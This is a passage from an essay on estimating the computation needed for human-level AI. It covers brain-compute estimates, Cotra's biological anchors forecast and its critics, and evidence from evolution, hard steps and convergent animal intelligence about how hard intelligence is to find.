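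The method assumes that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. Bray objected to models that reduce a synapse to one line of code, and Carlsmith's low estimate reduces it to one operation. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other signalling mechanisms are generally slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to performing tasks. He is less sure how much computation learning needs. One deep network that imitates a single neuron in detail could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. He finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger.

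Another method takes the computing power needed for a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Estimates based on the retina therefore span eight orders of magnitude.

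Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. A network that recognises ten images per second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If matching human vision takes 100 times as much computation, and this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

The energy method starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts could pay for at most

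20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If it used the multiplier circuits of current chips, the limit would be about 10^19 FLOP/s. Matching a brain could require more than these limits, since the brain's operations needn't resemble FLOP and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the requirement is far lower.

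In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He also warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

In 2020, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach his central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer exceeded the top of his range. Memory may be a tighter limit than processing speed. Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. But the main thing missing was the program, which the estimate doesn't help to design.

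### From a lifetime to a forecast

Machine learning offers a way to buy programs with computation, by training them. A person also trains, in a sense, from birth to adulthood. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central rate a brain performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

by the time its owner is 30. His wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26. The energy is easier to measure. Twenty watts for 10^9 seconds comes to about 5,600 kilowatt-hours.

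Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used such totals to forecast when a company could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she used several estimates of the computation needed for training, which she called anchors, including the lifetime sum.

Cotra didn't take the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP at face value. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) put the price of computation in 2020 at about $1 for 10^17 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million. If that were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Human technology also tends to be less efficient than its natural equivalent. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Cotra settled on a median of about 10^28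 FLOP for the lifetime anchor and gave it a weight of only 5%.

She put 65% of the weight on versions that use the brain's speed but take the cost of training from neural networks. As Alexander reconstructs them, they work as follows:

1. Raise the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^16, to allow for less efficient engineering.
2. Assume about 10 FLOP/s for each adjustable number in the network, which makes roughly 10^15 of them.
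3. Estimate from past networks how much data a network of that size needs. The result is about 10^30 FLOP for every second of "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

The horizon might be a second for typing the next word and years for running a company. Nobody knew which horizon applied to transformative AI, so Cotra used a range from one second to 10^9 seconds. Her median estimates of the training computation ran from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Her estimate based on the computation done over evolution was higher.

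To get dates, she projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much companies would spend. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Training runs that exceeded a lifetime

Training runs have since exceeded the unadjusted lifetime estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM in 2022. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, roughly 500 times the lifetime estimate. Neither model had the full range of human abilities.

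So 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods those companies used, but it may be enough with better ones. A child's brain doesn't start from random settings, as a network does, and it may learn by a more efficient procedure. How far Grok 4 overshot a human lifetime of computation also depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 used only five lifetimes' worth. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^30 FLOP and Grok 4 used one two-thousandth of that.

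Whether anyone has passed Cotra's adjusted median of 10^28 FLOP is harder to say, because that figure assumes the algorithms of 2020. If better algorithms make each FLOP 1.3 times as useful every year, which is roughly what she expected, the gain over five years is a factor of 3.7. Grok 4's training was then worth about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, a fifth of her median. If the improvement is threefold a year, as later estimates suggest, the factor is 243 and the same training run was worth 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, twelve times her median. Judging whether AI training has reached this brain-based estimate therefore requires knowing how fast algorithms have improved, which can't be learned by measuring the brain.

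### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Now suppose it had to list the brain's connections. If the list groups synapses by the neuron they come from and names only the target of each, at the same 37 bits per neuron as in the earlier count of possible brains, 10^14 synapses need

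10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if it did nothing but describe the brain.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that the human genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain, so it must contain compact rules for wiring. A rule such as "cells of type A connect to nearby cells of type B" could specify millions of connections in a few hundred bits. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could easily list the target of every synapse at 9 bits each. Zador thinks that much of what animals can do comes from inherited wiring rules, and that AI researchers could learn from them.

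Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested whether compact rules could produce useful networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024). They labelled each unit in a large network and trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to output the connection strength between two units from their labels. They then used the genome to generate a copy of the large network. The genome was up to several orders of magnitude smaller than the large network, yet on some standard tasks the copy performed nearly as well before any training as the fully trained original. The copy also adapted better to new tasks on harder problems, but not on simple ones.

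These experiments support Zador's claim that a short description can encode a lot of ability. They provide less evidence about how to find such a description, because ordinary training had already found the connection strengths that the small network learned to reproduce.

Cotra's genome anchor used the bound to estimate the computing power needed for training. She assumed a system that runs at about the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. Evolution could evaluate a genome only after an animal had grown up and lived with it, so she assumed a very long horizon, meaning that the system must run for a long time before each piece of feedback. Her median estimate was about 10^33 FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of 10%. Alexander explains that she hoped researchers could compete with evolution by searching over small codes that build large brains.

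One problem with the genome anchor is that genome size is a poor guide to ability. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and much of any genome has nothing to do with brains. The anchor may also match the genome to the wrong part of an AI system. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that a genome can build a learning algorithm that ends up holding far more information than the genome, just as a small folder of source code can train a network that fills terabytes. On that view, the genome corresponds to the code, which people write, and childhood corresponds to the training. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) is sceptical of the genome anchor and considers the lifetime anchor separately.

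There are 2^(6 × 10^9), or about 10^1,800,000,000, possible genomes of human length, a far smaller search space than the possible lists of 10^14 connections. At least one of these genomes, in a human egg cell that can read it, grows into a general intelligence. This shows how briefly a working design can be described, but not what share of the other descriptions work.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, thinks it is a mistake to estimate AGI's computing needs from the brain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he applies the same reasoning to energy. Nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that brains and AGI will use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because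 they don't know how either one uses it.

An earlier forecast supports Yudkowsky's doubts about brain-based estimates. Moravec put the brain at about 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI by 2010, when he thought supercomputers would be that fast. It did not arrive by then. In Yudkowsky's view, AGI needs less computation as people learn more about how to build it, so a biological estimate that ignores this will be too high. He also noted that Cotra's median forecast was about thirty years away, the same interval that an old joke attributes to all AI forecasts.

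The energy comparison works against a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but less well against Carlsmith's claim about how much computation is sufficient. Ten V100 chips draw up to about 3,000 watts, so they could not run a brain's worth of computation on the brain's 20 watts. But if Carlsmith is right about which signals matter, a program that reproduces those signals at 10^15 FLOP/s would do what the brain does, even if other programs might do it with less computation. His figure estimates how much computation is enough for that one approach, which is useful to anyone who could take it.

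Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, made a related defence of Cotra in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the method for setting limits on timelines. He argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, so if companies could afford even that by some date, they would probably have found something cheaper by then. This is a reasonable use of Cotra's estimates, though it gives up the median year that made the report famous.

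Cotra's model also accounted for better algorithms, which she expected to halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky answered that new ideas don't just make old methods faster. He said her rate implied that techniques from 2006 could have produced professional-level Go play with only 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's AlphaGo used a decade later. He found this absurd, since the methods that made AlphaGo possible barely existed in 2006.

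### How the forecast has fared

By 2026, Cotra's median forecast, in the 2050s, looked late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traced most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Using a comparison by John Crox, he reported that she had expected effective computation, the amount available adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of prices and spending were fairly close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while she had expected 30%. She based her rate mainly on a single image recognition paper, which found that the computation needed for a given result halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress on harder tasks would be slower. She had also said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

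Errors in a growth rate compound. Crossing the roughly twelve orders of magnitude in question takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but under 12 at 10.7-fold. An error of a factor of a thousand in the anchor moves the date by only three to five years, which is why Alexander found that removing the stranger anchors hardly changed the forecast. So an accurate date from the corrected model would be weak evidence that the brain was the right place to start.

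Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that the new paradigm he predicted hasn't appeared, since progress has mostly come from larger computers and steady improvement. I'd give Yudkowsky a little more credit, because the forecast was wrong about the growth of knowledge, and in the direction he predicted. But forecasters did measure that growth, which he had doubted they could do.

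*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) is harsher, arguing that Cotra was seriously wrong about the hard part, which was estimating how much computation AGI needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised her model, kept the framework but replaced the biological estimates with his own. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that bad timelines had influenced the foundation's spending.

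In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040. In her forecasts for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated that year.

Alexander also judges her horizons against tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He thought the shortest horizon had been ruled out, because systems had mastered tasks of a few seconds and were approaching a day's work. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has helped, and a model might learn to do a day's work from feedback that arrives every few seconds. METR's results therefore don't show which of her training estimates was closest. To find out, someone would have to train a system that meets her definition and count the FLOP, and the count would apply only to the method they used.

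## What evolution's success says about how hard intelligence is to find

Estimates based on a human lifetime leave out the search that produced the newborn's brain. Evolution carried out that search, the only one known to have found a general intelligence. Because evolution has no plan or understanding, its success would suggest that working designs aren't hopelessly rare or scattered, provided it wasn't extremely lucky. We can't tell how lucky it was from its success alone.

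### The argument from blind evolution

Moravec, the roboticist who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, also argued from evolution, comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought the various intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

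In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution's success. The argument from problem difficulty is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, doing so can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably manage it too, by whatever method they like. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers can run an artificial version of evolution on fast computers until it produces similar intelligence.

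The argument from problem difficulty assumes that whatever is manageable for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. This premise is optimistic about engineers, and the optimism needs support from something other than evolution. Someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the argument, since they would expect clever engineers to solve even problems that evolution couldn't. People certainly do better than evolution in some cases, and Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples. He treats the difficulty of a problem for evolution as an upper bound on its difficulty for us, because engineers can plan and use theory, while mutations are random.

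The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies instead on a premise about computing power, which is easier to check. Both arguments also assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that evolving it didn't take extraordinary luck.

### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. About 10^19 insects are alive, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they have 10^24 in total. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 in all.

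Suppose that nervous systems have been evolving for a billion years and that researchers want to repeat the process in one. The simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life, so each second it must cover

10^25 neurons × 10^9 seconds = 10^34 neuron-seconds.

The remaining input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude, while modelling groups of neurons together saves two or three compared with the simple model. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the costs are:

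| Level of detail | FLOP per neuron per second | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron in many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end should be about 10^34. At 10^31 FLOP/s, the simulation could perform only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes. The error doesn't change their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, a machine capable of 10^31 FLOP/s was about 100 years away,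 and one capable of 10^34 about 120.

Cotra also estimated the computation done over evolution, as one of her biological anchors. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain how she did it. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that neurons have existed for 10^16 seconds. The total is

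10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total, while the 10^31 FLOP/s at the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is a rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Converted to a total and corrected, the low end of their range is 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Cotra would have got the same figure if she had not rounded a billion years down to 10^16 seconds. Both estimates imply that all the nervous systems alive at any one time perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, although one assumes more neurons and the other assumes more computation per neuron.

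Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% and treated it as a soft upper bound, reasoning that methods people design should be at least as efficient as natural selection. The bound is very loose, at about 200 trillion times the computation xAI used to train Grok 4.

### What engineers could save

An engineer who wanted to evolve intelligence wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and intelligence often doesn't. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within a month has little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck when every small change makes an animal worse at reproducing.

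Engineers could avoid all of this. They could select for intelligence alone, give their simulated creatures a series of gradually harder tests, and start over if progress stalled. They also have electricity, so they don't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. They may be able to test a creature's abilities with far less computation than simulating its whole life would take.

Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings would be large but had no basis for estimating them, writing that they could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". A better estimate would require knowing how much of natural selection contributed to intelligence and how simple a test could be while still favouring it, and nobody has evolved a general intelligence on a computer to find out. Saving five orders of magnitude would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, still two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4, while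 saving 25 would reduce it to 10^16, which a single V100 chip could do in under two minutes.

The estimate also leaves out some of the computation needed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the computer would have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved as well as their neurons. His own upper-end estimate for the environment was at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But suppose each of Cotra's 10^21 animals needed 10^11 FLOP/s to simulate its surroundings, about what a very modest graphics card provides. The environment would then take 10^32 FLOP/s, ten million times as much as the nervous systems, and the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list another critic's figure of 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules.

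Shulman and Bostrom doubted that an environment needs to be nearly so realistic, and thought an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, but that would make the estimate harder to produce. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and gave up when they realised that any answer would be speculation about what evolution might have needed, whereas the anchor was meant to use what evolution actually took.

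All these figures cover evolution on a single planet. If intelligence evolves on only a fraction p of planets with life, researchers would need to simulate 1/p planets on average to find it. Ahuja and Schmidt report one proposed correction for this of up to six orders of magnitude, or a million planets, but p could be far smaller than one in a million.

### Why evolution's success is weak evidence

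Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms produce intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the earliest nervous systems to human brains. Human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolving human-level intelligence therefore takes extraordinary luck and happens on only one planet in 10^1000.

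In both scenarios, people on a successful planet who studied their own history would find that evolution had produced them. On the planets where evolution failed, there is no one to report the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In Hard Intelligence, re-running evolution until it succeeded would take around 10^41 × 10^1000 = 10^1041 FLOP, but the people on the one lucky planet could easily conclude that 10^41 was enough.

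Shulman illustrates the problem with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably have evolved on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth isn't the same kind of evidence, because people would find intelligence on their own planet however hard it was to evolve.

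### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, such as all members of civilisations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses that imply many observers over those that imply few.

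Suppose there are only two ways the universe could be, and you initially think them equally likely. In both, 1,000 planets have life. In the easy world, 500 of those planets develop civilisations, and in the hard world only one does. All civilisations are the same size. You then notice that your planet has a civilisation.

If the easy and hard worlds are equally likely to begin with, and a civilisation arises on one in two planets with life in the easy world but one in 1,000 in the hard world, then finding a civilisation on a random planet with life would make the odds 500 to 1 in favour of the easy world. But under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with members of civilisations as the reference class, you are certain to find yourself on a planet with a civilisation in either world, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply the probability of each world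 by the number of observers in your situation. The easy world has 500 times as many, so the odds are again 500 to 1.

Other evidence can still change your mind under SSA. Suppose clever animals unrelated to the dominant species exist on 80% of civilised planets in the easy world, and have an 8% chance of existing on the one civilised planet in the hard world. Seeing such animals makes the easy world ten times as likely as the hard one. Under SIA, the same evidence raises the odds in favour of the easy world from 500:1 to 5,000:1.

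With Shulman and Bostrom's numbers, SIA makes Non-hard Intelligence about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. SIA does leave some room for intelligence to be difficult to evolve. Because humans evolved late in Earth's history and see no aliens, SIA favours worlds where intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, or where something stops civilisations from spreading through space.

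Many people will find it hard to believe that you can learn so much about biology just by noticing that you exist. SIA also implies that if you give any chance to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, you should become certain that it does. Someone who accepts that consequence can treat the premise of non-hard evolution as settled. Anyone else needs evidence that could have turned out differently, and the two main sources are the timing of evolution and the other animals on Earth.

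### Hard steps and the time they take

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution shows that intelligence is rare. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through that period. If intelligence typically needed much less time to evolve than a planet like Earth has available, people should have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if the time needed were about as long as the Sun lasts, because biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence would typically need far more time than a planet has, and that Earth is one of the rare exceptions.

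He proposed that evolution had to get through one or more hard steps, which his later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts that his original candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with an example about picking locks. People each have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. A lock that takes ten hours on average has a small, nearly constant chance of opening in any given minute, so if it opens within the hour, it is about equally likely to do so in any of the 60 minutes. The average time among successes is 29.5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a lock that takes a million years on average.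 The people who succeed can't tell from their times which lock was harder.

The same reasoning limits how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. If the planet is habitable for a total time T, then among the planets that succeed,

the share that finish by time t ≈ (t/T)^n.

Humans appeared when t/T was about 0.8. By that point, 80% of successful planets would have finished if there were one hard step, 41% if there were four, and 21% if there were seven. The 21% figure matches Hanson's own calculation. The share falls to about 1% with 20 hard steps and about one in 10^97 with 1,000. The average time left at the end is T/(n + 1), so having 1.1 billion years left out of 5.6 billion suggests about four hard steps. Shulman puts the plausible range at zero to seven.

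Evolution can't have depended on thousands of lucky steps in succession, each saving billions of years. But we can infer almost nothing from the timing about how hard each step was. A step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would leave the same record as one with a chance of one in ten. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence about how rare working designs are, because the rarity could be concentrated in a single step.

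The hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, so two of them are unlikely to fall close together. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. If the arrival of humans was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that any of the other six also fell within the last 6 million years is at most about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. So there are probably not several extraordinary innovations between an ape's brain and ours, though there could still be one. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, describes how it might have happened. One easily evolved part of the brain works with a crude version of a second part, until a very lucky change produces a much better version of the second that the first can use straight away.

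It would be good news for engineers if evolution's hard steps came early, because engineers don't have to reinvent cells or multicellular animals. But there is now evidence that the origin of life, at least, wasn't hard. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that earlier analyses had found life's early start on Earth compatible with almost any underlying difficulty. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, took the selection effect into account and used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. He found odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions. If so, any luck that evolution needed came after life began.

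### Whether the delay came from the environment

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason humans should have arrived much later than evolution needed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) argues that there are several geological reasons. For most of Earth's history, for example, the air had too little oxygen for people to breathe. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, or the last 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need oxygen too, though much less of it.

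On this account, no step was hard, and each innovation came fairly soon after the environment allowed it. Photosynthesis produced the oxygen, and the timing of later innovations depended largely on how long it took to build up. Life and photosynthesis itself began before there was much oxygen, so the researchers suggest that their timing depended on other conditions, such as the cooling of the oceans.

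They also question the main evidence that some steps were improbable, that each seems to have happened only once. They examine five popular candidates for such steps, the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. An innovation might happen only once because it is improbable, or because the first species to make it takes up all the available space or changes the environment so that it can't happen again. It might also have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out.

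The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily the evidence could disappear. The ancestors of plants and algae began to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But *Paulinella* absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago and is well on the way to doing the same thing. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

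Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. If they are right, astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets, whereas such atmospheres should be rare if photosynthesis was a hard step.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that an unsuitable environment might have delayed any one of the steps, but that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The major innovations are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the intervals between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, which would otherwise be a coincidence. He also thinks the lack of visible aliens shows that some step toward spreading through space is extremely improbable.

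The even spacing is decent evidence, but there are only five candidate steps, and the people who proposed them had some freedom to choose. Hanson had suggested even spacing as a test of which steps were hard, so a list of popular candidates may favour steps that pass the test. The lack of aliens is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the improbable part may come after intelligence evolves. Civilisations might be common but never travel between stars.

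Both explanations could also be partly true. Suppose a lack of oxygen held evolution up for 2 billion of the 5.6 billion years. That leaves 3.6 billion years for hard steps, and having 1.1 billion of those left over suggests there were about two such steps.

If the delay was mostly geological, engineers can ignore it, since a computer simulation doesn't need to wait for oxygen to build up. That would hardly change the computation needed to rerun evolution, because counting only the last 400 million years would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 4 × 10^40. More importantly, it would mean that evolution usually produces intelligence when conditions allow, so one planet's worth of computation might be enough.

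### Intelligence in crows and octopuses

Evidence from convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages, is much less subject to the selection effect, because observers have to find intelligence among their own ancestors but not in other animals.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, and they remember things, signal to one another visually and use tools. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and use deception to protect their food stores.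 Elephants, which separated from our lineage about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to complex learning, memory and tool use. This is good evidence against many versions of Hard Intelligence. But they point out several ways luck could still be hidden.

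The animal lineages that evolved intelligence separately all inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Even if neurons were extremely unlikely to evolve, every intelligent animal would still have them, so the number of intelligent lineages doesn't show how likely neurons were to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made intelligence possible later. Eyes show how separate lineages can depend on a shared inheritance. They evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in a common ancestor.

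The lineages also shared a planet, so they may not have evolved intelligence independently. If the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs gave both mammals and birds their chance, crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same piece of luck. Octopuses are better evidence because they live in the sea and their lineage separated from the others much earlier.

Another possibility is that the brains of crows and octopuses work well for those animals but couldn't be extended to human abilities, however long evolution had. Similarly, a chess program plays better than any person but can't easily be turned into anything else. Nobody knows whether these brains are limited in this way, because nobody has seen the descendants of a crow or an octopus become generally intelligent.

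### Why human-level intelligence has one example

Only humans have the full human range of abilities, so convergent evolution can't show that the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was easy. The lack of a second such species doesn't show that it was hard either, because the first species to develop technology can spread across the planet and take over the way of life that a second would need. Mills and colleagues note that Neanderthals may have been a second species with human-like intelligence, and that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. But Neanderthals were close relatives with very similar brains, so their intelligence would not count as a separate discovery by evolution.

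Mills and colleagues also argue that nearly every ability behind human technology exists to some degree in other animals, including tool use, communication and passing on what they have learned. If so, people may differ from other animals mostly in degree, which would make it less likely that human intelligence required a single extraordinary step. But the right combination of ordinary abilities could still be very hard to find.

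### What this implies about rarity and about copying brains

Evolution tried very few of the possible designs. One rough estimate puts the number of creatures that have ever lived at 10^30 to 10^40, while there are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible genomes of human length. But evolution modifies genomes that already work instead of picking them at random. The offspring of a viable animal are usually viable too, whereas a random string of DNA wouldn't grow into anything. If evolution's success wasn't a fluke, it shows that working designs are connected by small changes, each of which leaves an animal that can survive and reproduce. A search of this kind could succeed even if working designs were an extremely small fraction of the possible ones.

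The advice to search near the brain assumes that working designs cluster together. Human variation is direct evidence of such clustering among genomes. Two unrelated people differ at several million positions in their DNA, and almost everyone is generally intelligent, so a great many genomes close to a working one also work. But these genomes all grow into brains made of the same cells. Writing a program that borrows one of the brain's algorithms is a much larger change, in a different search space, and human variation doesn't indicate whether such a program will work.

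Clever animals give some indication of how similar working designs for intelligence have to be. A mammal's cortex is a layered sheet. Birds lack this sheet and have most of their forebrain neurons packed into clusters, while most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. All three plans support tool use and flexible learning, so the layout of the human brain is probably not essential for those abilities, although it might be for the ones that only people have. Animals can't show whether something other than neurons would work, since every example uses neurons.

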